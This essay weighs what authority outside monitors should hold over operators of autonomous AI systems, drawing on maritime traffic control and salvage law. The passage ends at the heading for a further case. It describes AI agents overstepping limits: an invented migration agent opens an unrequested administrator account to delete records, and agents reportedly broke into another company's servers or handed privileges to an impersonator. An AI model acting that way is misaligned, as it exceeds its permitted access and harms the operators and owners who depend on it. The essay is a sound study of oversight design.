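# Should a third-party monitor be able to override the operator of an autonomous AI system?

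## Monitors, operators and the kinds of authority over a running system

Suppose a delivery company has set an AI agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one overnight. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. This one copies a batch of records, checks the copy, deletes the originals and moves on to the next batch. An outside firm monitors the agent's logs under a contract. At two in the morning, the firm's analyst sees that the agent has opened an administrator account that nobody asked for and is using it to delete records faster than before. She calls the company. The engineer on duty thinks the account is a clumsy but harmless shortcut and wants to carry on, because the vans can't leave at six without the new database.

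The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and is responsible for what it does from moment to moment. A third-party monitor is a person, body or separate system that watches the operation and does not take orders from the operator. Under advisory monitoring, the monitor may inform, warn or recommend, and the operator decides. A binding command is an order that the operator must follow, or that takes effect without the operator's consent. An override replaces the operator's decision with the monitor's, by stopping the system or by directing it.

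Much of the writing on "human oversight" of AI is about operators overseeing their own systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines such oversight as the mechanisms through which humans monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system, and observes that with generative AI much of this work falls to users, who are the operators in this case. When a third-party monitor disagrees with the operator, a rule that humans must have the last word does not settle which of them should have it.

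### The grades of authority

The table lists the levels of authority between watching a system and running it, from lowest to highest, and what each would allow the analyst to do.

| Grade | What the monitor may do | The analyst's case |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Watch the system and its records | She reads the agent's logs |
| Inform | Pass on what it sees | She tells the company about the new account |
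| Warn with a duty to answer | Require a reasoned reply | The engineer must explain within ten minutes why the agent may go on |
| Veto beforehand | Refuse an action before it happens | No deletion starts without her approval |
| Halt | Stop the running system | She suspends the agent |
| Direct | Order a different course | She has the agent keep copying but delete nothing |
| Take over | Run the system itself | She logs in and finishes the move |

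The first three grades are advisory and the other four are binding.

Outside monitors of AI companies currently rank low on this scale. In November 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which gives the terms of a six-week assessment inside OpenAI. Transluce's staff may read the raw reasoning of several models, and the unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. The published terms include no power to stop anything. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three other assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR.

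An accident on the London Underground suggests that the duty to answer is more than a courtesy. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, Oren Perez (2026) recounts how smoke filled a carriage near Holland Park station in 2013. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked, but nobody told them that it had. Seeing no response and unable to open the doors, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

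Industrial law often gives different people at the same site different grades of authority. California's refinery rules let any employee recommend a shutdown, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. A US federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant. Instead, the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order for up to sixty days when a lawsuit is impracticable.

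Designers of AI systems have developed similar scales of authority. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on the control of robots, describes five modes of human oversight: review afterwards, approval before every action, approval only for high-risk situations, interruption at any time, and takeover. None is a warning that someone must answer, presumably because the human in that design is already in charge.

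### Stopping, steering and reaching the machine

Stop authority is limited to vetoing the system's actions or halting it. Steering authority is the power to tell the system what to do instead. Stop authority can amount to steering, since a monitor that vetoes every option but one has in effect chosen that option.

Steering the agent takes more knowledge than stopping it, because the analyst has to know a better course and how to carry it out, not just that going on is worse than stopping. John McDermid, in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), argues that people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills, and that the knowledge should come from somewhere other than the system itself. The analyst can recognise an irregular account from the logs, but she probably doesn't know which records the depot needs by six. *From Language Models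 to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly treats "the human in the loop" as several positions with different information and different delays, so a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command.

Authority over the operator is also different from direct access to the machine, and either can exist without the other. The firm might have a contract requiring the company to suspend the agent when told to, which works only if the engineer obeys in time. Or the firm might hold a control that cuts the agent off whether or not the engineer agrees. In July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. It controlled its own servers but had no authority over OpenAI.

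Direct access to an AI agent can mean access to the software that acts on the model's output, rather than to the model itself. As Perez explains, a model sends an email by producing a request, which a conventional program with the right account carries out. Somebody who revokes the program's credentials has stopped the email, whatever the model produces next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for permissions that someone can withdraw mid-task and an enforcement point that can block a call. A consent screen at the start provides neither. Many existing checks are weaker than they look. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) notes that the software around a coding agent enforces some checkpoints, while others exist only as instructions. Burak Oktenli, writing on military systems for the Modern War Institute, wants the binding check outside the model because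 an adversary who controls the model's inputs can use them to defeat its own restraint.

Direct access also creates the risk that someone else will use it. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

### False alarms and missed hazards

A false alarm is an intervention, or a call for one, when continuing would have been safe. A missed hazard is a failure to intervene in time when continuing was dangerous. Both errors can occur with the red stop button on an escalator. In February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps caught his shirt. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and that McCluskey died ten days later. Washington's transit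 authority had earlier worried about false alarms. It didn't advertise its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

Moving authority from one party to another trades these errors against each other, and the arithmetic is short. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked it out for firms choosing projects in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). Let *p* be the probability that one judge approves. If two judges must both approve, the probability that a project goes ahead is *p*². If either approval is enough, it is *p*(2 − *p*). For any *p* between 0 and 1,

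*p*² < *p* < *p*(2 − *p*).

The difficulty is that the inequality holds for both good and bad projects, so a rule that lets fewer bad projects through also blocks more good ones.

The operator and the monitor can take the place of the two judges, with "carry on" replacing "approve". In this invented example, each would let 90 of 100 safe actions and 20 of 100 dangerous ones continue.

| Rule | Safe actions stopped | Dangerous actions let through |
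|---|---|---|
| Operator decides alone | 10 in 100 | 20 in 100 |
| Either party may stop | 19 in 100 | 4 in 100 |
| Both must agree to stop | 1 in 100 | 36 in 100 |

Giving the monitor authority to stop the system moves it from the first row to the second, which cuts missed hazards by four fifths and nearly doubles false alarms. If the monitor can only advise stopping, the result depends on how often the operator complies. The system stays in the first row if the operator ignores every warning and moves to the second if the operator obeys them all, even without a binding rule. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, control room operators attributed several high-pressure alarms to a familiar condensate problem and carried on, and the release killed four workers.

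The calculation assumes that the two parties err independently. If the analyst and the engineer read the same log and have the same blind spots, a second opinion barely changes either error rate. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once, which transferring authority alone cannot do. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) finds the same trade-off in committees of fixed size, where requiring more members to agree means fewer wrong approvals but more wrong refusals.

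Having several monitors who can each halt a system alone makes wrongful halts more likely. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that when each of several well-meaning agents can act on their own judgement, the act happens more often than is optimal. This applies when the act is a halt. If five independent monitors would each wrongly stop one safe action in ten, together they would stop about 41 in 100.

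### The safe state

A process plant may be dangerous to stop, unlike the systems discussed so far, where stopping was safe if sometimes wasteful. A refinery or chemical reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or in mid-reaction, and the running process keeps it stable. If someone just cuts the power, the reaction may run out of control, or the vessel may rupture and release toxic or flammable gas, which the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the shutdown sequence in advance. An operator responds to an alarm, and if that fails, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves shuts the plant down in a set order, with relief valves and physical containment as backup.

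That sequence ends in the safe state, a condition in which a halted system does no further harm. The safe state may not be the same as being switched off. Machinery standards distinguish a stop that cuts power immediately from one that brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts power.

The 2013 rail disaster in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, shows that outsiders can cause harm by shutting a system down when nobody has made sure it will be safe once it is off. That July, an oil train was parked on a slope above the town, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following railway instructions. With the locomotive off, the air pressure leaked away. The train rolled down into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed forty-seven people.

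The time a system needs to reach a safe state varies a great deal. McDermid's examples are a driverless car, which may need tens of seconds to reach the roadside, and a ship, which may need several days to reach port. Stop authority is enough when the safe state is close. Otherwise somebody has to run the system until it gets there, so a monitor with only stop authority needs the operator's cooperation or a shutdown sequence built beforehand. London's train alarms reflect this. The passenger's handle applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only sends a message to the driver, who can carry on to a place where people can get out.

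To stop an AI agent cleanly, someone has to resolve every task it has scheduled and every instruction it has sent. If the analyst suspends the agent at ten past two, some records will exist only in the old database and others only in the new one. That may still be better than letting the deletion continue, but the depot cannot work from either database. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) questions whether kill switches and rollbacks will always be effective for agents, since some of their actions are irreversible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) includes an emergency off switch for its most autonomous class of agents, but lists what happens after someone uses it as an open question.

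### Questions for any stopping power

Perez asks four things of any arrangement for stopping a machine:

- What can be stopped, at what point, how quickly and with what collateral harm? He calls these the technical affordances.
- Who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection?
- What evidence justifies a stop? A plant has thresholds fixed in advance; the analyst has an odd account and a hunch.
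- Whose knowledge counts? Any bystander can judge a trapped rider on an escalator, while a reactor calls for certified expertise.

Perez raises two further questions, outside his list of four, that matter when the person who stops the system is not the person who runs it, and one of them is liability. Oktenli complains that when a machine acts faster than anyone can review it, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision", and an operator could say the same about a monitor's halt. If the vans stay in the depot because the analyst was wrong, somebody has to bear the loss, and a monitor that never bears it has little reason to avoid false alarms.

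The other issue is how control returns to the operator after a halt. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 787 and let each aircraft fly again once its operator had modified the battery system by an approved method. The delivery company's agent has no such condition for resuming operation, and Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully specifies when operation may resume. Without a condition for resuming, a monitor authorized to halt the agent for an hour may in practice be able to halt it permanently.

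### Three positions

Some hold that responsibility should stay undivided. The operator usually knows the system best and bears the consequences when it fails, and giving a second party binding powers causes delay and possibly contradictory orders. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that even when oversight works, it can undermine the main value of agents, which is that they act on their own. Proposals for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its models, have mostly not challenged this position. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over a hundred signatories, asks for independence, access like that of senior staff and unfiltered reporting to the board, but not for the power to halt a system.

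The case for an independent power to stop a system rests first on the operator's incentives, because an operator who profits from continuing has little reason to interrupt it. The engineer with vans waiting is a mild example. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Perez wants a public emergency authority to be able to order interruption at the level of the infrastructure that AI runs on. But halting too broadly can do damage. When the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, a district court faulted it for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

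Graded authority gives the monitor more power as the stakes rise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, calibrated to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. Oktenli's version would let a military system gather sensor data on its own but require a human's explicit approval for a strike. Both schemes grade the control that developers, deployers or commanders have over their own machines, and giving some of that control to an outsider goes a step further. This step is attractive because it reserves binding power for actions that nobody can undo, but someone must set the thresholds beforehand and someone must judge at the time whether the system has crossed one. The delivery company might have agreed to a veto over bulk deletion but only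 to observation of the copying. The analyst could then have held back the next batch at two in the morning, and the telephone argument would have been about whether an unexplained administrator account was reason enough to halt the rest.

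## Shore traffic services and the ship's master

Ships in busy ports have had outside monitors since the 1940s. A vessel traffic service is a shore station, run by or for a government, whose staff follow the shipping in an area and speak to the ships by radio. The operator they watch is the ship's master, or captain, who commands the vessel and is responsible for its safety. Near a port, a local specialist called a pilot is usually also on board to guide the ship, but the master stays in command. When the station and the master disagree about a manoeuvre, the master decides. That has been the international rule since 1985, although governments have rewritten it twice, giving the station's instructions more weight.

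### What the station sees and what it may say

Liverpool opened the world's first harbour surveillance radar in July 1948, and Long Beach in California followed in March 1950, according to *Vessel Traffic Services*, an overview by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Radar let people ashore follow ships through fog, and radio let them talk to the bridge. Most large ships now carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts the ship's name, position, course and speed. Ships report to a shore station when they enter its area and keep listening on a set frequency. The station's watchkeepers combine the reports, radar and AIS signals with weather and tide data into a single picture of the traffic.

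A watchkeeper sends four main kinds of radio message, and a ship must respond differently to an instruction than to the others. The table follows *Provision of a VTS* (2021), guidance from IALA, the international association of lighthouse and navigation-aid authorities.

| Kind of message | Example | What the ship should do |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Distance and bearing from a fixed mark | Take it into account |
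| Advice | Alter course or speed | Take it into account |
| Warning | You are leaving your route towards shallow water | Take it into account |
| Instruction | Keep clear of this area | Comply, unless safety or the marine environment gives a reason not to |

Information relays what the sensors show, while advice adds a professional opinion. IALA wants watchkeepers to say the label, such as "warning" or "instruction", before the message, because people under stress, often speaking a second language, can easily mistake an order for a suggestion.

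A station can also set speed limits, assign anchorages and require ships to get clearance before they leave a berth or enter a channel. Clearance lets the station veto a movement before it starts, with little disruption, since a ship refused permission to leave its berth is still tied up. But the station cannot take control of a ship. It has no connection to the rudder or the engine, so it can act only through the people on the bridge.

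### The rule from 1985 to 2021

By the early 1980s some in the industry feared that the stations would start navigating ships from the shore. IMO's first full guidelines, *Guidelines for Vessel Traffic Services* (resolution A.578(14), 1985), were partly meant to calm those fears. They warned stations not to intrude on the master's job of navigating safely or come between the master and the pilot. A station with the legal authority could still instruct a ship to change its sailing plan, for instance by taking another route or staying in a specified place. The master could depart from the changed plan if he judged that good seamanship or special circumstances required it, but a ship that did not do as the station asked was to report why. Even an instruction was therefore close to a warning that the ship had a duty to answer.

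Twelve years later, Resolution A.857(20) replaced those guidelines with IMO's *Guidelines for Vessel Traffic Services* (1997). Instructions were now to be "result-oriented only", leaving the course and engine manoeuvres to the master or pilot. A station could tell a ship to be out of the channel by nine o'clock, for example, but not to turn twenty degrees to starboard. The 1997 text also left decisions about navigation and manoeuvring with the master, without the earlier condition about seamanship and special circumstances.

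A rule like this separates stop authority from steering authority fairly well in open water, but less well in a narrow channel, where a ship may have only one way to reach the required result. A group of governments and maritime bodies asked IMO to drop the phrase because, according to IMO's *Revision of the Guidelines for Vessel Traffic Services (Resolution A.857(20))* (2019), people read it in different ways and it restricted what stations could say when safety was at stake. The international associations of pilots and of shipmasters were among the sponsors, which is a little surprising because the phrase protected their members' independence.

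The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 401 (M+F) Amendment 3 Navigation* (2022), which applies the current guidelines to British ports, records that IMO adopted them as resolution A.1158(32) on 15 December 2021. Ships should now comply with the station's instructions unless "contradictory safety and/or marine environment protection reasons exist". The 2019 draft allowed an exception only for safety. It also provided that masters who disregard an instruction may have to report on what they did. Another clause leaves the master's "ultimate responsibility for all aspects of the operation of the ship" unchanged.

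These two clauses are in tension. IALA takes an instruction to be legally binding unless the master considers that there is a contrary reason, so the master judges whether the exception applies. The same guidance keeps the old limit on the content of orders, barring watchkeepers from using phrases such as "Stop Engine" and "Hard to Starboard". If a master flatly refuses an instruction, the station can do little at the time. Its government can later report the ship to the state where it is registered, which should then take action. A government may make participation in a traffic service compulsory only within its territorial sea. States have separate powers to take command of ships in danger.

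### Why the master keeps the decision

A large ship doesn't move exactly where it points, because it slides sideways in a turn and the current carries it. The rudder takes time to act, and its effect varies with the ship's speed and load. The people on the bridge can see the rudder angle, the engine response and the swing of the bow together. A watchkeeper ashore sees the resulting movement on a screen some seconds later, while watching several ships.

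A master on a first visit may know the harbour less well than the station does, which weakens local knowledge as a reason for leaving decisions to the master. IMO's answer is to put a pilot with that knowledge on the bridge. The station still knows more about other ships, including where they are going and what they have said on the radio. If knowledge is split this way, it makes sense for the station to decide whether there is room for a ship to move and for the master to decide how to move it.

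IMO left national courts to decide, case by case, who is liable when an accident follows compliance with a station's guidance, and told the authorities that run stations to consider the legal consequences. If the station orders a turn and the ship runs aground, the master can blame the order and the station can blame how the master carried it out. Leaving navigation to the master avoids much of that argument. It may also make watchkeepers timid, since they can't be blamed for giving an order if they only ask a question.

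### Cosco Busan, San Francisco, 2007

On 7 November 2007 the container ship Cosco Busan left Oakland in fog and hit the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge. NTSB's *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan with the Delta Tower* (2009), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the morning largely from the ship's voyage recorder. ("Allision" is the term for a moving ship striking a fixed object.)

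The pilot boarded at about 06:20. At 06:37 he told the Coast Guard's San Francisco traffic service that he meant to pass between the Delta and Echo bridge towers, a gap of 2,200 feet. When he asked about visibility ahead, the station reported an eighth to a quarter of a nautical mile all the way to the Golden Gate and did not object to his going. The ship left its berth at about 08:00. Around then the recorder picked up a crew member saying in Mandarin that American ships would not be under way in such conditions.

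At 08:22 the pilot asked the master what some red triangles on the electronic chart were. They marked buoys on either side of the Delta tower. The master replied, "This is on bridge". The pilot later told investigators that he had steered for the triangles because he believed the master had pointed out the centre of the span. He began a left turn at 08:23. About two to three minutes later the ship was heading almost parallel to the bridge, and he put the rudder to starboard and ordered full ahead to turn it.

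A watchkeeper did not notice that the ship was out of position for the gap until about 08:27, when it was a third of a nautical mile from the bridge. The watchkeeper called the pilot, told him that AIS showed him on a heading of 235 degrees, and asked what he intended. The pilot answered that he was coming round, was steering 280, and still meant to use the Delta–Echo span. The watchkeeper acknowledged this and gave no warning, advice or instruction. At about 08:30 the ship struck the protective fendering at the base of the Delta tower, which tore a 212-foot gash in its side. Nobody was hurt, but about 53,500 gallons of fuel oil ran into the bay and the clean-up cost more than $70 million.

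A binding order at 08:27 would probably have come too late. At ten knots, the ship would cover a third of a nautical mile in two minutes, little more than twice its own length. It could not have stopped in that distance, and the pilot already had the rudder over. The watchkeeper also had no sound basis for ordering a particular turn. The 235 degrees was the ship's direction of travel over the ground, while the recorder showed the bow swinging through about 261. The NTSB concluded that the figure may have confused the pilot about his heading. A binding helm order would have been based on the same mistake of treating 235 degrees as the heading.

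Two minutes earlier, when the ship was nearly parallel to the bridge, an order to abandon the approach might have worked, and it would have left the pilot to handle the ship. The station's staff had the ship's position on screen and knew which span the pilot had chosen. They lacked an earlier alert, and more authority would not have given them one.

The order most likely to have prevented the accident was one to stay at the berth. The station needed only the visibility figure it had given the pilot at 06:37 to issue that order, and the ship was already safe where it was. The drawback would have been false alarms, because most ships that leave in fog arrive without trouble, and a port that holds them all will delay many unnecessarily. The Coast Guard already had the power to control movements in poor visibility. The NTSB treated the use of that power as a safety issue in the case and asked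 the Coast Guard to tell its watchkeepers clearly when it expected them to direct ships. San Francisco's harbour safety committee later advised large ships not to set out through the tightest parts of the bay with less than half a nautical mile of visibility. With a threshold fixed in advance, a watchkeeper does not have to overrule an experienced pilot on a hunch.

The accident also raises a problem for the argument from undivided responsibility. The master was responsible for the ship throughout, but he left the navigation to the pilot, and the investigators named his ineffective oversight among the causes. They also blamed the pilot's prescription medicines, which had impaired his thinking, and the lack of a proper discussion between the two men before departure. The station could not see any of these problems. Its watchkeeper called the pilot by his personal designator, which made the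 master less likely to notice that someone ashore was worried about his ship.

### Helge Ingstad and Sola TS, Norway, 2018

The San Francisco station had the ship on its screen but reacted late. The station at Fedje, on the Norwegian coast north of Bergen, lost track of one of the two ships. Accident Investigation Board Norway described what happened in the first part of its report, published in 2019.

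In the early hours of 8 November 2018, the frigate Helge Ingstad was sailing south through the Hjeltefjord at 17 to 18 knots. Its AIS was in passive mode, receiving other ships' signals but sending none. The crew had reported to the Fedje station by radio when they entered the area at about 02:40. The frigate then appeared on the station's radar only as an echo without an AIS label, and the watchkeeper did not monitor it as it moved down the fjord.

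At about 03:45 the tanker Sola TS, loaded with crude oil, told the station that it was leaving the Sture terminal. The station warned neither vessel about the other. Some of the tanker's deck lights were on for the crew working there, which made its navigation lights harder to pick out. The frigate's bridge team mistook the cluster of lights for a stationary object near the terminal.

A few minutes before four, the pilot on the tanker saw a ship approaching and asked the station which one it was. The watchkeeper didn't know. By the time the watchkeeper suggested that it might be Helge Ingstad, the collision was little more than a minute away. The pilot called the frigate and asked the crew to turn to starboard immediately. The bridge crew replied that they couldn't turn until they had passed the object on their starboard side. That object was the tanker, and the two ships collided at 04:01:15.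 Seven of the 137 people on the frigate suffered minor injuries, and the Navy lost the ship.

If the station had given that last request as a binding instruction under the 2021 rule, the bridge team would have had to comply unless there were contradictory safety reasons. They sincerely believed there were, because a turn to starboard looked to them like a turn into an obstacle. The exception protects a crew whether it sees a danger the station has missed or is wrong about what it sees. Without the exception, the frigate might have turned, perhaps in time. But it would have been obliged to trust a station that had been unable to name the approaching ship a few minutes earlier, and the same rule would bind other ships when the station is mistaken.

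A quarter of an hour earlier, when the tanker announced its departure, the frigate was still nearly five nautical miles away, and the station could have kept the tanker at the terminal until the frigate had passed. Telling the frigate's crew that a loaded tanker was leaving Sture might have been enough, because it would have given them a reason to doubt that the lights were stationary. The investigators faulted the station for failing to inform the ships in time and to organise the traffic around the tanker's departure. They traced these failures to the Norwegian Coastal Administration, which ran the service and had not set up adequate safeguards for monitoring, and to equipment whose automatic plotting and alarms did not suit the job. The watchkeeper had the necessary information at 02:40 but no longer had it in mind at 03:45, and more authority over the ships would not have changed that.

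### Crewless and remotely operated ships

Much of the case for the master assumes that someone is on the bridge. In May 2026, IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, for ships that may have nobody there. The text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026). The code covers cargo ships but not warships. U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. A working group should begin planning a trial period in December, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), and IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 that would enter into force in January 2032.

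PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that a crewless ship still has a master, who keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. Day-to-day control may lie with a remote operator, a qualified person who runs some or all of the ship's functions from a centre elsewhere. One centre may run several ships, but needs a separate certificate for each. The company must document how it divides tasks between itself, the centre and the ship, and the ship's certificate comes with a summary of who does what. These records matter because, under IMO's definitions, the "agent" responsible for a control action can be a human or software.

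The code uses "override" to mean taking over control of functions that are running autonomously or remotely. This is a narrower idea than a monitor replacing the operator's decision. For example, a remote operator who takes the helm from the ship's own navigation system has overridden it, even though the same company stays in charge. The code lists vessel traffic services among "third parties", along with ports, pilots and people in distress, who engage with the ship but are not involved in operating it. Under that definition, the shore station remains outside the ship and communicates with it, as it has since 1985.

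The reasons for keeping it there are weaker than they were. A master ashore can't feel the ship slide or look out at the lights of a tanker, and works from screens as the watchkeeper does. The remote centre will normally still have better data on its own ship, including the rudder and engine readings that nobody at the San Francisco station could see, and unlike the station it is connected to the controls. But these advantages last only as long as the data link. If the link fails, the watchkeeper may still be able to see the ship on radar when the master can't see anything, and nobody will be on the bridge to answer a radio call.

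For such cases the code provides a fallback state, a planned condition that the ship enters when it can no longer stay within its approved operating limits. The ship must be able to remain in this state safely and eventually recover from it. A shore station that could trigger the fallback would, for the first time, have real authority to stop a ship, without needing to know how to steer it. The code's definitions don't include such a trigger. Before anyone added one, the company and the station would have to agree on a fallback for each stretch of water, because a ship that stops its engine in a tidal channel keeps moving with the current.

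## States that take command of ships in danger

If a ship's master refuses an instruction from a traffic watchkeeper, the watchkeeper can do little except report it afterwards. But once damage makes a ship likely to sink or spill its cargo, the government of the nearby coast can order the master to move the ship, can put somebody else in charge of it and, as a last resort, can destroy it. Governments wrote a power of this kind into international law after a wreck in 1967 left Britain unsure of its rights.

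### The Torrey Canyon and the 1969 convention

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon, registered in Liberia, ran onto a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. The reef lay outside British territorial waters, so the ship came under Liberia's authority, although its oil was heading for British beaches. Salvors spent more than a week trying to pull it free. When the hull broke, the British government sent aircraft to bomb the wreck and burn the remaining oil. *The Sea Empress Disaster* (Johnson and Butt, 2006) puts the spill at 120,000 tonnes. According to the marine insurer Skuld (2012), a committee of scientists defended the decision to let the salvors try first, but the legal questions went to the forerunner of the International Maritime Organization.

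The resulting treaty, the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969), took effect on 6 May 1975. It lets a coastal state act against a foreign merchant ship on the high seas, but only after a collision, stranding or other casualty. A tanker's poor condition is not enough, even if the ship seems likely to break up later. The state must also face a "grave and imminent danger" from oil pollution to its coast or to interests such as fishing, tourism and public health, and have reason to expect major harm.

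Before acting, the state must consult the other countries affected, especially the one where the ship is registered. It must also tell the owners, and anyone else it knows to have a stake, what it plans to do, and consider their views. It may consult independent experts from a list that the IMO keeps. In extreme urgency it can act without taking these steps and notify people afterwards. The operator can therefore usually give its views before the state acts, but it can never block the action.

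Under the treaty, whatever the state does must be proportionate to the damage it faces. The state must weigh how large and how likely the damage is if it does nothing, how likely the measure is to work, and how much damage the measure itself would cause. Sinking a ship for a one-in-ten chance of saving a beach would be hard to defend. The state must stop once it has removed the danger, and it must pay for any damage it causes by going beyond what was reasonably necessary, so a government that raises a false alarm bears part of the cost. The treaty does not require a state to pay compensation for waiting too long.

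### The Sea Empress and Lord Donaldson's review

At about eight in the evening on 15 February 1996, the tanker Sea Empress was entering Milford Haven in south-west Wales with a pilot on board and 130,018 tonnes of light crude oil in its tanks. It missed the middle of the channel and hit rocks. By Johnson and Butt's figures, the grounding released 2,500 tonnes of oil. Another 69,300 tonnes, about 97 per cent of the total spill, escaped during the salvage operation, which ended when the ship reached port on 21 February.

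HM Coastguard's *Marking 30 years since the Sea Empress oil spill* puts much of the blame on divided authority. The port, the ship's operators, government agencies and commercial salvors shared responsibility in the first critical phase, and nobody had statutory power to overrule the salvors on environmental grounds. It identifies the damaging decision as refloating the ship on a rising tide instead of holding it firmly aground. The ship drifted back onto the rocks and grounded repeatedly, tearing open more tanks.

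MAIB, Britain's marine accident investigator, was less critical of the first move, which shifted the ship to deeper water in the early hours of 16 February. It called the decision prudent because the salvors could then secure the ship and assess its condition properly. If that is right, a commander with full powers might well have approved the same move. That commander would also have had the same four tugs, which had too little pulling power between them, and the same published information on the local tides, which was simplistic and inaccurate. The argument for a single decision-maker is stronger for the following days, when several parties with different aims had to keep deciding what to do with the ship as its condition worsened.

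One of those aims was commercial. The salvors were working under a "no cure, no pay" contract, which rewards them for saving property and, where possible, the environment. Comité Maritime International's *The Development of Environmental Salvage* (2018) explains that the value of the rescued ship and cargo limits the reward, however much pollution the salvors prevent. If the ship and cargo were worth £50 million and a spill would cost the coast £200 million, the salvors would have a much stronger financial reason to save the ship and cargo than to prevent the spill.

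The government asked Lord Donaldson, a retired senior judge, to review who should command such operations. In his 1999 report, he concluded that accidents at sea vary too much and worsen too quickly for ministers to make the operational decisions. He recommended that a representative decide in the public interest and that ministers be kept informed, since Parliament may hold them to account later. The Independent's obituary, *Lord Donaldson of Lymington*, calls the new post "a sort of 'salvage supremo'". Robin Middleton became the first Secretary of State's Representative for maritime salvage and intervention on 4 October 1999, according to Hansard (2002), the record of parliamentary debates.

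The Representative works for the Maritime and Coastguard Agency but, when using the minister's powers, acts as an officer of the Crown outside any department, according to *Secretary of State’s power to give safety directions* (2025), a guide by the law firm Ashfords. *The United Kingdom National Contingency Plan for Responding to Marine Pollution Incidents* (Maritime and Coastguard Agency, 2024) lets the Representative decide without asking anyone higher up. The Representative is expected to consult others where time allows but need not accept their advice. This single command covers salvage and the containment of pollution at its source, while other bodies run the rescue of people and the clean-up at sea and on shore.

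Donaldson also thought that once an accident is serious enough for the government to give orders, the government should stay responsible for overseeing the whole operation. It could leave competent salvors alone, but doing so would mean approving their plan. The Representative can't later claim, as a silent adviser could, that the decision belonged to someone else, and so has a reason to examine the salvors' plan before anything goes wrong.

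### What the Representative can order

The powers are in Schedule 3A of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995*, which Parliament added in 2003. The Representative may give a safety direction after an accident that has created a risk to safety or a risk of significant pollution, if the direction is necessary to reduce that risk. The direction can go to the ship's owner, master or pilot, the salvors, the owner of a hazardous cargo or the harbour master. It can require them to do almost anything with the ship, such as move it or keep it still, follow a given route, unload the cargo, or start or stop a particular salvage measure. Under a separate power, the Representative can order a ship to be moved or kept out of a place within British waters even if there has been no accident. The Representative can also make the owners of coastal land let people ashore and provide room for repairs.

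The differences from a traffic instruction are large.

| | Instruction from a traffic station | Safety direction |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Safe movement of shipping in an area | Removing a risk, usually after an accident |
| Grounds for not complying | Contrary reasons of safety or environmental protection | A reasonable belief that complying would seriously endanger human life |
| If the master refuses | A report to the state of registration | A criminal charge, and someone else may take control |

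A master who disobeys a safety direction because he thinks the ship will run aground and leak has a defence only if lives are also at serious risk or he can prove that he tried as hard as he could to comply. Under the law, the Representative now makes the judgement about pollution, and the master is left only the judgement about people's lives.

The penalty for disobeying is a fine, and in England and Wales a prosecution needs either the consent of the Attorney General or the authority of the Secretary of State. A fine may do little to deter a shipping company with a valuable cargo. The stronger sanction is that, if a direction hasn't worked or wouldn't work, the Representative can authorise another person to take control of the ship, or arrange to sink it. Intentionally obstructing that person is a separate offence. The Representative can act through people who are already alongside or on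 deck.

The schedule also requires the Representative to withdraw a direction once it is no longer necessary and to consider objections from anyone subject to it. The state pays compensation if its action was not reasonably necessary or caused damage out of proportion to its purpose. Powers over pollution apply up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, or up to the boundary with a neighbouring country's waters. Powers over safety apply only within 12 nautical miles and generally exclude foreign ships that are just passing through.

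### MSC Napoli, 2007

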